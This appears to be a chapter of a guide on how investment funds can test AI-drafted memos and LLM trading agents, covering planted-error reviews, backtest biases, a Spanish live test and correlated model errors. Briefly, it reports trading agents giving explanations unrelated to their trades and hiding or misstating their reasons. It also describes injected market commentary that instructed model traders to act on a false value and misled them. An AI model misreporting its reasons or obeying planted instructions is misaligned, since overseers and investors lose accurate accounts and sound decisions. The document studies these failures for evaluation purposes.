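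Recording a reviewer's view before they see the model's answer also exposes the worst outcome of a review, in which the reviewer drops a correct judgement for the model's wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. In about 7% of the assessments with AI, an expert replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after bad advice.

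Memos are harder to score than single estimates because a reviewer can accept one paragraph and reject the next. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring how much of the text people change and how often they check sources. The amount of text changed is a poor measure on its own. Correcting the pump maker's margin from 14% to 11% changes one character, while a reviewer who polishes every sentence may not have checked any facts.

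### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure detection is to plant errors. Someone outside the review team takes memos that have already passed a careful check, inserts known mistakes and mixes them with unaltered memos. If reviewers catch 14 of 40 planted errors, their detection rate is 35%, but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be from about 22% to 50% (the 95% interval by Wilson's method). To have an 80% chance of noticing that a new procedure had raised detection from 35% to 50%, the firm would need about 170 planted errors before the change and 170 after.

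A rate of 35% would be unimpressive but not unusual. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the errors and about the same share of the omissions.

If reviewers find real errors as often as planted ones, the firm can estimate how many errors they miss. Luo and colleagues found 0.74 refuted claims per memo. A reviewer who catches 35% of these and signs ten memos a day lets through about five wrong claims a day.

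Tests of AI systems that review scientific papers offer a useful design. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), each paper appears in one clean copy and three altered ones. Each altered copy contains four errors of different types. Across the three copies, each type of error appears in a subtle, a clear and a blatant form. The clean copies show how often a reviewer reports an error that isn't there. A memo is much shorter than a paper, so one error per altered copy is probably enough.

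The planted errors should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. A fund could delete the lost customer from one memo, present an adjusted margin as the reported one in another, and put a full-year figure under a quarterly heading in a third. The fund should report detection rates separately for each type of error, because an overall rate of 35% could mean that reviewers caught most of the wrong numbers and none of the omissions. Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble real ones, and Litvak acknowledges this about the errors in the papers.

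If one reviewer catches 35% of errors, whether adding reviewers helps depends on how the firm combines their answers. With three independent reviewers and a majority vote, detection falls to 28%, because two people rarely notice the same error. If the firm follows up every flag that any of them raises, detection rises to about 73%, but false alarms also increase.

The firm should tell staff that it plants errors, but not when. It should also keep a list of the planted errors and hold back every altered memo, because a planted error that reaches the portfolio manager can do the same harm as a real one. Reviewers who know about the test will probably look harder. This helps the fund, but it means the measured detection rate applies to reviewers who expect a test.

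### Comparing accepted and overridden calls

Some firms will prefer to judge reviewers by results. Suppose a model recommends buying 100 shares. The reviewer accepts 80, of which 52 (65%) beat the market, and rejects 20, of which 11 (55%) do. The higher success rate among the accepted shares suggests skill, but if gains and losses were of similar size, the fund would have done better to buy all 100, because most of the rejected shares also beat the market.

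The comparison misleads because reviewers reject the calls that look doubtful, and those calls tend to do worse whether or not rejecting them was wise. The same problem affects comparisons between people, since an analyst who covers biotechnology will have more bad outcomes than one who covers electricity companies.

It is better to compare what the fund earned when a reviewer overrode the model with what it would have earned on the same call by following the model. Funds can do this more easily than banks, because a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the borrower would have repaid, but anyone can look up how a rejected share performed.

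That comparison shows whether overrides helped, but it misses bad calls that the reviewer accepted. To find those, a colleague can review a random sample of accepted memos without knowing the first decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends such audits, and recommends that reviewers give written reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree. Assigning memos at random would also make comparisons between reviewers fair, although few funds would want to take analysts off the companies they know.

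Share prices are so noisy that it takes a long time to tell whether overrides improve returns. If the gain from one override varies with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the fund needs about 1,800 independent overrides to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of two points. Few reviewers will make that many in a career. Testing reviewers with planted errors can give a usable answer within a few months.

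### Signs that review has become a formality

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person formally reviews the work but lacks the time, knowledge, evidence or authority to judge it. Ordinary records often contain signs of this, though most could have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
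| Reviewers approve memos of 50 claims in a few minutes | Software has already settled most of the claims |
| Nobody opens the linked filings | Reviewers read them before the memo arrived |
| First views almost always match the memo | The cases are easy and the model is good |
| Reasons for approval repeat the same sentence | The memos are routine updates |
| No objection has ever changed a trade | Analysts settle objections before the memo reaches the portfolio manager |
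| Overrides do not rise when someone plants more errors | None |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds a test of whether reviewers can still do the job themselves, in which they occasionally look for planted faults without a machine's help. An analyst who has spent two years reviewing memos without writing any might do badly at this without anyone having noticed.

### When more intervention makes decisions worse

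None of this means that reviewers should intervene more often. *To Trust or to Think* lists several tasks, including choosing medical treatments, spotting fake reviews and predicting loan defaults, in which people working with an AI did worse than a more accurate AI alone. For calls that can only be right or wrong, the effect of overriding is

change in accuracy = override rate × (2q − 1),

where q is the share of overrides that turn out to be right. Overriding helps only if q is above one half. The German bankers' overrides were right slightly less often than that, which cost them about three points of accuracy. A manager who responds to a low override rate by demanding more overrides will probably make q fall, because reviewers will start rejecting calls that they had little reason to doubt.

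The formula treats all mistakes as equal, but a fund has to give more weight to the ones that lose more money. A portfolio manager who makes nine slightly harmful changes and then stops one ruinous position may still do more good than harm. Such cases are too rare to show up in a test, so data can't settle whether managers should be allowed to make these changes.

A workable compromise is to treat facts and judgments differently. A reviewer can check in the filing whether the margin is 11% or 14%, and should correct a wrong figure without asking anyone. To overturn a recommendation, the reviewer could be required to name something that the model didn't have or didn't use, and the firm would record whether these overrides turned out to be right. For example, the reviewer could reject a pump maker because its largest customer is leaving, but not because industrial shares feel expensive, unless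 the reviewer has a record of being right about that.

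## Testing a model's stock picks before money depends on them

A reviewer can check a memo against the company's filing, but a trading signal is a forecast, which only later prices can confirm or refute. A fund therefore has to test a model's signals on many decisions before trading on them. Tests on past decisions can mislead because the model's training data may include the outcomes, and live tests take years to produce strong evidence. In the best-controlled tests so far, models have rarely beaten simple rules. A live test by staff of Spain's securities regulator found large gains, but it lasted only ten months.

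### Why a good explanation isn't enough

The reasons a trading agent gives may have little to do with its choices. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six models trade 56 large US stocks through the crash of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and most of 2026. Two of the models then repeated the test, once without headlines and once with each company's headlines swapped for another's. In the normal runs, these models cited news as the reason for 29% of their trades, yet they earned about the same in all three conditions. After a bad headline they sold 31.4% of the affected holdings, and 31.2% when Wang hid the headlines. They were probably reacting to the price. A reviewer who read "sold on weak guidance" would have had no reason to doubt that explanation. Ren and colleagues also list cases in which agents hid or misstated why they traded.

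A model can also report its reason for a pick accurately but act on it too late. The five models that made regular trades favored stocks with good news, but the news score had a correlation of only 0.004 with the next week's returns relative to the market, because prices had mostly moved before the agents could buy.

A test compares the results of a model's picks with what would have happened otherwise. Wang replaced each stock an agent traded with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent without skill would land at the 50th percentile of the random results on average, and these agents averaged the 54th.

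### Tests that contain the future

Look-ahead bias is a flaw in historical tests in which the model has information from after the test date. That information can come from the data it is given or from its training.

If a company publishes good results at 16:05, five minutes after the New York market closes, a backtest that matches headlines to prices by calendar date will buy the shares at the 16:00 close and count the whole overnight jump as profit. Wang tested this with a simple rule that buys a stock for a day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade in 2026. When it received headlines at the minute of publication and traded at the next opening price, it lost 0.07%.

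A firm can check for such leaks the way it checks its reviewers, by planting some. Wang's software replays a recorded run with all data after a chosen day replaced by random data. If anything the model saw before that day changes, information from the future has leaked into the test. The software caught all 48 planted leaks when it used days on which the agents made decisions. When it used days at fixed points in the calendar, it missed 12 of the 16 leaks in the 2026 runs.

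Correct timestamps don't help if the model's training text covers the test period. When Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how particular stocks had moved in 2022, it got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. In a companion study of 598 earnings announcements, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), Wang gave the same model only a ticker and the dates. It correctly predicted the direction of the share price reaction for 59.2% of announcements before its training cutoff (the date its training text ends) and 53.3% after it. With 56 stocks there can't have been many more than 170 announcements after the cutoff, so part of the drop may be chance. A Gemini-based agent given company names earned 0.33% per announcement before its cutoff and lost 0.26% per announcement after it.

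Training data that covers the test period inflates some backtests much more than others. Ren and colleagues cite research in which agents lost 51% to 62% of their Sharpe ratio (average return above cash, divided by its standard deviation) once the test moved past the model's training cutoff. They also cite a study that found only a modest bias in forecasts based on news. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes models trained only on text up to a fixed date. A trading signal from one of them had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 when the training data ended before the test period, and 3.65 when the data included it.

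Several methods reduce the bias, and each has a cost:

- **Testing only after the cutoff** removes the model's memory of the period, but it leaves little data, as *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, add that markets also change after the cutoff, so a fall in returns does not prove that the earlier ones came from memory.
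- **Hiding names and dates** is cheap but incomplete. Kodak's shares rose about 318% in a day in 2020 after news of a government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. A model that has read about this will probably recognise the story without the name.
- **Training models on dated text** avoids the problem if the dates are reliable, but it is expensive, and the fund ends up testing a different model from the one it wants to use.
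- **Damping the memory** is a newer idea. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, use a prompt that brings out what a model remembers, then reduce the influence of those memories on its answer. For the most affected of five small models, this cut returns in the remembered period by 67%. The three larger models' results for 2025 hardly changed.

A fund can combine the simpler methods by running each test with and without company names, asking the model what it remembers, and giving most weight to results from after the model's training cutoff. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025) recommends tuning the parts of a system that the fund controls on one period of history and testing them on the next, with a gap between the two so that commentary written after an event can't leak from one period into the other.

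### Stocks that survived

A test can also be biased if its stocks are chosen using information from later dates. Wang's 56 companies are among the largest today. Held in equal amounts, they returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, because the list leaves out companies that have since shrunk or failed. This is called survivorship bias. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of language models in trading and found the same weakness in subtler forms. One agent, FinCon, chose from companies with more than 800 news articles across its training and test periods, so a company could qualify because of news coverage during the test. None of the 14 studies where this check applied reconstructed which companies were on the list at the time and what happened to those that left.

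Li, Kim and colleagues built a test called FINSABER to remove these advantages (*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, 2025). They reran two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent. FinMem's developers had reported a gain of 62% on Tesla over six months to April 2023, while the shares fell 20%. In the rerun over the same dates, FinMem gained 20% with GPT-4o mini and 5% with GPT-4o. Both results beat holding Tesla, but the agent lost money on Microsoft with GPT-4o mini and on Amazon with GPT-4o, so its performance depended heavily on the choice of stock and model.

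The researchers then tested the agents from 2004 to 2024 on companies drawn at random from the index's members at the time, including some that later left the stock exchange. Holding the shares returned 6.7% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.32. FinAgent returned 4.5% with a ratio of 0.09, and FinMem lost 0.1% a year. FinAgent did better on stocks that had recently risen, earning 14.0% a year against 9.9% for holding them, but its Sharpe ratio was much lower, at 0.10 against 0.38, and its return beyond what the market explained could easily have been chance. The models' training data probably covered much of the period, which should have helped them.

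Those agents are old now, but newer models have not reversed the result. In 91 runs, Wang found no significant alpha, which is the return beyond what the portfolio would have earned from its exposure to the market and to styles such as growth. A rule that followed price trends made more than every agent in 2020 and 2026. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a test on Chinese stocks, one model's stock selection added roughly zero return and the others' lost money. In *LiveOption* (2026), agents that traded options typically lost money. Wang's models were not the strongest available, and they used only public prices and news about very large companies. A fund with better data might do better, but it would need evidence that it does.

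### What a track record can prove

Suppose a signal really does work. The information ratio is its average yearly return above a benchmark, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. The t-statistic, which measures how far a result stands out from chance, is roughly

t = information ratio × √years.

By convention, a t-statistic of about 2 counts as significant. A signal with a ratio of 0.5, which would please most managers, takes (2 / 0.5)², or 16 years, to reach that level, and a signal with a ratio of 1 takes four. In Wang's runs, one year's alpha had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points, so an agent would have had to beat the return expected from its exposures by about 14 points for the result to be significant.

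A model's returns also vary from run to run. When Wang reran a model and changed only the random seed, the two returns differed by 5.2 points on average. By comparison, the best and worst models' average returns in 2026 differed by 8.7 points. More runs reduce the noise from the model, but as Xu and colleagues note, they don't create more market history.

Picking the best of many strategies makes the problem worse. After one year, the measured Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If a fund tries 100 independent worthless strategies, the best will have a ratio near 2.5 by luck, and there is a 90% chance that at least one will have a t-statistic above 2. If an agent invents and tests 1,000 such strategies overnight, the best will have a ratio near 3.25.

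The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for this. David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed it in 2014. If returns are close to normally distributed, it is approximately

DSR = Φ((S − S₀) × √T),

where S is the best strategy's measured yearly Sharpe ratio, S₀ the ratio that the luckiest of the worthless strategies would be expected to show, T the number of years, and Φ the function that turns a distance from the average into a probability. The full formula also allows for lopsided returns and extreme losses. Take a strategy with a ratio of 2 after one year. Tested alone, S₀ is zero and the result is 0.98. As the best of 100, S₀ is 2.5 and the result is about 0.3. To reach 0.95, the strategy would need a ratio of about 4.2.

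Counting the trials is the hard part. Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations, each run five times. A researcher who picks the configuration with the best average has chosen among 12 options, and one who picks the best single run has chosen among up to 60. The effective number of trials is smaller because similar prompts give similar trades. Nobody can estimate that number without a log that includes the failures, which is why the missing count of Man Group's rejected proposals matters. None of the 18 studies Xu and colleagues reviewed applied this correction or a similar one. FinMem's developers chose its risk setting based on returns in the test period.

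The last step in the test is to subtract costs from the returns. Xu and colleagues cite a rerun of the agent system TradingAgents in which the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.22 after costs.

### Ten months of Spanish stocks

A live test avoids look-ahead bias because nobody knows the outcome yet. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) ran one at Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, for *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, which presents their own views rather than the regulator's. On the first trading day of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score all 35 companies in Spain's Ibex 35 index from 0 to 1. For each model and method, they bought the five companies with the highest scores, bet against the five with the lowest, and held the positions until the end of the month.

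They compared three ways of prompting. In the simple version, they asked the model which stocks would beat the market. The structured version prescribed six weighted categories, such as valuation, growth and news sentiment, with two measures in each. In the third, a person went through each structured answer with the model and had it correct its errors.

The researchers found 22 types of failure, in four groups.

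| Group | Types of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding data | Wrong company; invented figures; mismatched periods; misread tables; erratic searching | Used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German company, for Spain's Amadeus IT |
| Interpreting it | Misunderstood ratios; precise figures from vague text; misused formulas; mixed currencies; inconsistent scaling; unsuitable measures | Treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign |
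| Calculating | Wrong sums; old results carried over; skipped steps; arbitrary values for missing data; different answers to the same prompt | Gave a score of 0.71 when the inputs made 0.56 |
| Checking and explaining | Corrections not carried through; shortcuts for some companies; default scores; half-read attachments; arbitrary discounts; scores without a stated basis | Gave every bank 0.85 |

The paper gives no error rates because they depend so much on the prompt and the model. The failures became less common as the companies updated their models, but failures in all four groups still occurred in January 2026.

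The returns rose with the amount of guidance. The table shows the average monthly return above the index, with the study's t-statistics in brackets.

| Model | Simple | Structured | Structured, with human correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.7% (−0.6) | 1.5% (1.4) | 3.0% (2.0) |
| DeepSeek | 0.7% (0.4) | 2.4% (1.2) | 2.7% (1.7) |
| Gemini | 0.9% (0.6) | 2.8% (2.9) | 3.0% (3.1) |
| Perplexity | 0.5% (0.3) | 2.3% (3.1) | 3.5% (3.0) |
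| Average | 0.35% | 2.24% | 3.04% |

The corrected portfolios had an average information ratio of 0.68 a month, or about 2.4 a year, which is remarkably high and probably won't last. A signal with a good long-run annual ratio of 0.5 would have an expected t-statistic of only about 0.5 after ten months.

The results are also less statistically significant than the study reports. It marks four of the 12 combinations as significant at the 1% level, but with only ten observations that requires a t-statistic of 3.25, and none reaches it. The four do pass the 5% threshold of 2.26, but their t-statistics include an adjustment for correlation between months, which is unreliable with so few months. Without it, Perplexity's two best results fall to about 2.2 and 2.1, and only Gemini's still pass at 5%.

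Other choices make the returns hard to interpret. The portfolio bets both for and against stocks, but the researchers compared it with an index that only holds them, so the market's direction affects the excess return. They don't mention deducting trading costs or the cost of borrowing the shares they bet against. They also don't separate returns due to stock picking from returns due to investment styles such as momentum, although momentum was one of the measures in the structured prompt. The models changed during the test, and Perplexity doesn't disclose which model answers a query.

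Adding official filings gave mixed results. They raised the average excess return of the simple prompts from 0.35% to 1.0% a month, but with DeepSeek included, the structured prompts' return fell from 2.2% to 1.7% and the corrected prompts' from 3.0% to 2.0%. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk emphasise the figures without DeepSeek because it often failed to read long attachments. That is a fair reason, but they excluded it after seeing the results. Perplexity with correction and filings beat the index by 40.2% over the ten months, but it was the best of 21 combinations.

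Ten months of testing can show that the models make certain errors, that simple questions produce unreliable picks, and that the procedure works in practice, but not that a model picks stocks well.

### Was the human correction a fair test?

Correction added 0.8 percentage points a month to the average return, but monthly excess returns varied so much that a ten-month average has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A direct comparison of the corrected and uncorrected portfolios would be more precise because they overlap, but the study doesn't report one. Across all 35 stocks, the share of correct calls fell from 57.9% to 57.1% after correction, or by about three calls in 350.

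A bigger problem is that the corrections could continue after the first trading day of the month, when positions started. The researchers set out to use only information from before the month began, and may well have done so, but someone who has seen a share fall 4% will find it hard not to look more closely at its high score. The study describes no blinding. It also has no comparison group in which the models rechecked their own work without a person, so it can't show how much of the gain came from human judgment.

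Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk reasonably call the corrected results an upper bound on what the models can attain. A reviewer should replace accounts taken from the wrong company, whatever the effect on returns. To find out whether corrections also make money, a fund would have to finish and log each one before the market opens, then track the corrected and uncorrected portfolios side by side.

### What a live record should contain

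Most of the information a fund needs to keep is easy to record at the time and impossible to reconstruct later. The list below draws mainly on recommendations from Xu and colleagues and from Wang.

| Record | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Stock list, benchmark, holding period, measure of success and end date, fixed before the first score | Choosing the most flattering version afterwards |
| Every prompt, model and setting tried, including failures | Mistaking the luckiest trial for a good one |
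| Each score with its time, model version and source documents | Look-ahead bias and silent model updates |
| Original and corrected scores, with the time of each correction | Crediting reviewers with gains they didn't add |
| Several complete runs of the same setup | Mistaking the model's randomness for skill |
| Returns after commissions, price spreads and borrowing costs | Profits that exist only on paper |
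| Results for the index, a trend rule and random stocks from the same sector, plus market and style exposure | Paying for returns that an index fund would have earned |

The test record should also keep results that its owners later withdraw. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), which covers agents trading cryptocurrencies with users' money, labels its main claims as firm or provisional and marks three earlier findings as retracted.

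No fund will wait 16 years, and no model stays in use that long. Scoring each pick is quicker than scoring each month's portfolio. If a model is right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, about 1,100 independent picks are enough to reach a t of 2. At 35 stocks a month that takes nearly three years, and longer in practice, because stocks in the same market tend to move together. Each new model version should start its own record, though the fund can run it alongside the old one for a few months to see how far their picks differ. A fund that wants to trade sooner can begin with an amount it is prepared to lose and decide in advance what result would justify adding more.

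## When several models, or many firms, make the same mistake

A fund that doubts a model's memo or signal can ask a second model, which takes minutes and costs a few dollars at most. If the two agree, the portfolio manager feels safer, but agreement is less reassuring when models make the same mistakes, and measurements so far suggest that they often do. The problem also exists on a larger scale, because thousands of investors now rely on models from a handful of companies.

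### The jury argument

The case for asking several models goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who worked out in 1785 when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose three advisers are each right 60% of the time and err independently. The majority is right if all three are right (0.6³, or 21.6%) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%), which makes 64.8% in total. With eleven such advisers, the majority is right 75% of the time. For three advisers who are each right with probability p, the general formula is

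chance that the majority is right = 3p² − 2p³.

If the three advisers are copies of one another, the majority is right 60% of the time, as often as any one of them. Real models fall between identical copies and independent advisers because they make correlated errors, meaning mistakes on the same cases and in the same direction. The usual measure is ρ, the average correlation between the errors of each pair of models, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones.

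ρ determines how many independent models a group is worth. If each model's error has variance σ², the average of n models' answers has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. The average of m independent models would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number of independent models = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 3 models | 7 models | Any number of models, at most |
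|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
| 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

If the correlation between models' errors is 0.5, a fund could consult every model on the market and still have the equivalent of fewer than two independent opinions. In the pump maker's case, a second model that reads the same press release will probably repeat the 14% margin, and a third would add little.

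### Three models that nearly always recommended buying

Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, measured this correlation on live investment calls. From 17 February to 24 November 2026, Zhang's software asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek for a daily view on up to 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies. Zhang counted a buy call as right if the share price had risen about a month later, and a sell call as right if it had fallen.

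All three models made a buy or sell call on the same stock on the same day 189 times, and Zhang could score 177 of these. The correlation of the models' errors was 0.96, so the three were equivalent to 1.03 independent models. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the average model. By Condorcet's formula, a majority vote of three independent models with that average accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

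The models agreed because they nearly always recommended buying. Unanimous buys made up 97.0% of the joint calls in calm markets and 95.6% after the market fell. In calm markets, a unanimous buy call was right 61.9% of the time, while 53.2% of all the stocks rose. So the three models' unanimous buy calls beat random picks from the same list by at most nine percentage points, and some of that gain came from owning stocks that swing more than the market. Zhang also proves that as a shared lean towards buying grows stronger, the accuracy of unanimous buy calls falls to the share of all stocks that rise.

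The models disagreed more often than the 0.96 correlation suggests, but mostly on days when one of them recommended holding, which Zhang left out. Two models that both recommend buying a stock are bound to be right or wrong together. The omission matters most for DeepSeek, because a sell call is dropped when the other model recommends holding. DeepSeek made 205 sell calls, 27.5% of its total, compared with 1.8% for Claude and 8.5% for Gemini. Of the 161 scored joint calls that Zhang could assign to a calm or falling market, 155 were unanimous buys, three were unanimous sells and three were split, so they include at most six of DeepSeek's sell calls.

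Those disagreements may be more informative than the agreements. When a larger share of DeepSeek's calls were sells, the Nasdaq-100 tended to do worse over the following month. The evidence is thin, because DeepSeek made a median of only four calls a day and the result is barely statistically significant. DeepSeek's sell calls also did not reliably pick the right stocks to sell. After Zhang's trading rule sold a stock on DeepSeek's advice, the price fell 58.5% of the time, compared with 51.4% for stocks chosen at random on the same dates, and that difference could be due to chance.

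Zhang built the system, chose the stocks and designed the trading rules, and the data cover one market, nine months and a single sell-off. The monthly windows also overlap, so the 177 calls contain much less information than 177 independent bets would. The exact figure of 1.03 will not carry over to another fund, but a fund with a log of its models' calls can repeat the method in an afternoon.

### Better models share more errors

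*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a Stanford leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random guessing among them would have produced a match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers per question, pairs that were both wrong matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing.

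Models from the same company or with the same underlying design were more likely to make the same errors, but so were accurate models from different companies. On the Stanford leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that when two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, are both wrong, they would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. A fund that buys the two best models available is therefore likely to get two that make the same mistakes.

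Some of this agreement is less worrying than it looks. Certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also choose the same ones more often than if they guessed at random. Accurate models mostly miss questions that are very hard or have a faulty answer key, and when the key is wrong, good models agree because they are right. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from judging a company.

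The finding still bears directly on using one model to check another's work. Kim and colleagues had the best model from each company grade the others, treating the grader's own answers as correct. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. They underrated models more accurate than themselves. Suppose a checking model is wrong on half of the claims that the memo's model gets wrong, and makes the identical mistake in 60% of those cases. It will then confirm 30% of the memo's errors, giving the reviewer a reason to skip them.

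Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of job applicants that a model ranked highest. With 20 firms whose preferences were unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20% got none. A small company that most models rate poorly could have the same trouble finding investors, though nobody seems to have tested this.

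### Correlated trades and the variance floor

Investors' mistakes usually cancel out to some extent. If one fund overpays for a share because it misread a trend, another is probably selling it because of a different mistake. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested how far this holds when models do the trading. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They then split each model's orders into a corrective part, which responds to the gap (for example, buying at $100 because the share is worth $120), and a remainder, which reflects everything else, such as a habit of chasing trends.

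The correlation between two models' non-corrective trading rose with their general ability, as measured by a public ranking and by a test of knowledge and reasoning. Sharing a provider made no clear difference. There were only seven models, and each appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the reported significance is probably overstated. The seven also did not include the strongest models of their time. But Kim and colleagues found a relationship in the same direction, using far more models and a different task.

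If n models trade at once, the variance of their average non-corrective trade is

variance = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / n,

where σ² is the variance for one model. The second term shrinks as more models join, but ρσ² remains however many there are, so Ross and colleagues call it a floor. They put the variance for a single model at 0.021 and the floor at 0.010, which makes ρ about 0.48. Seven models would bring the variance down to

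0.010 + 0.011 / 7 ≈ 0.012.

Seven independent models would bring it to 0.021 / 7, or 0.003. The seven actual models are therefore equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred would be equivalent to 2.1. A fund would use the same formula for its own panel.

The floor measures how much of the models' trading pushes in the same direction for reasons other than fair value. It does not measure error, because the non-corrective part of a trade includes reasonable responses to a trend or an analyst's view. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that such responses can be useful on average.

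### A simulated market and a false story

Whether that is harmful depends on what the models have read. Ross and colleagues built a market in one share, with a dealer quoting prices, some traders who bought and sold at random, and some traders run by a single model. The fair value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to $90 after two thirds. The more of the random traders they replaced with a model, the closer the price stayed to fair value. When they replaced all of them, the average gap was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models that placed larger orders for a given gap kept the price closer to fair value, and Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, traded most cautiously.

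The researchers then added eight pieces of market commentary to every model's instructions in every round, all claiming that the stated fair value was 25% to 30% too high. With this commentary, each additional model trader made prices less accurate. When models did all the trading, the average gap between price and fair value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Orders moved the price towards fair value 68% of the time for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, compared with 100% for all three when the commentary was harmless.

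This shows what could happen under extreme conditions. The commentary included an instruction to trade on the lower value, every model received it every time, and no trader had both other information and an interest in betting against them. Tests on single agents have found smaller effects. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which 69% of tailored fake news items reached a trading agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade.

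Each simulated market contained only one model, so the correlation between different models, which rose with capability, could not affect the results. Ross and colleagues have shown that capable models trade alike and that a market made up of copies of one misled model goes wrong, but not yet that a market of different, more capable models would be less stable than a market of weaker ones.

### Models that herd less than people

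Some experiments suggest the opposite. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 laboratory study of 32 financial professionals, using four models as the traders, two of them versions of Claude. Each trader receives a private hint about what an asset is worth, sees the trades made so far, and decides whether to buy or sell. Herding means ignoring the hint and following the crowd.

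The models acted on their own hint in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models ignored their hints because of what others had done in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did so, they usually traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. They also found that the models relied too much on their hints, since other people's trades also carry information, and that swapping the hints' colours, so that red meant good news, made the models' choices mostly irrational.

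The result does not settle the worry about shared models, which Hansen and Lee say they did not study. Their traders received different hints, so anyone who followed a hint added new information to the market. Two funds that give the same filing to the same model have the same hint. They can place the same order without imitating each other, so a low tendency to imitate offers little protection.

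Markets made up of model traders can also misprice assets. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) filled simulated markets with traders run by 14 models, one or two at a time. The asset they traded was worth 14, which anyone could calculate by dividing its average payment of 0.7 a round by the 5% interest rate. The models expected recent price rises to continue, and bubbles formed. The bubbles were smaller when instructions suppressed such habits and larger when instructions encouraged them. Instructions are therefore another source of correlation, since many firms could copy the same template or buy the same product.

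### What happened when ChatGPT went down

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) uses 21 ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024 as a test in real rather than simulated markets. For 2,340 stocks with plenty of trading by individual investors, He compared each five-minute interval in an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

During ChatGPT outages, individuals' trading volume fell by 5.6%, which suggests that a noticeable number of them had been relying on it. Stocks also moved together less. The strongest common pattern in prices across the market explained 11.4% of stocks' movement during outages and 17.0% at other times. Volatility fell by 9.0% and trading became slightly cheaper. When ChatGPT was working, heavy selling by individuals tended to push prices down briefly before they recovered, as one would expect if many people had overreacted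 at once. This pattern was weaker for companies with a lot of recent news, perhaps because the model then has more to draw on than one obvious story.

The estimated 27.5% fall in market-wide volatility is hard to believe at face value, because trading by individuals fell by only 5.6% and they account for a minority of US trading. Professionals may have been using ChatGPT too, in which case the effect is real but has little to do with individuals. Or the outages may have happened to coincide with quiet periods. Market-wide volatility is the same for every stock at a given moment, so the 1.56 million observations amount to 21 episodes and their comparison days, and a few unusual ones could change the estimate a lot. The study also has no data on what anyone asked ChatGPT or which accounts used it.

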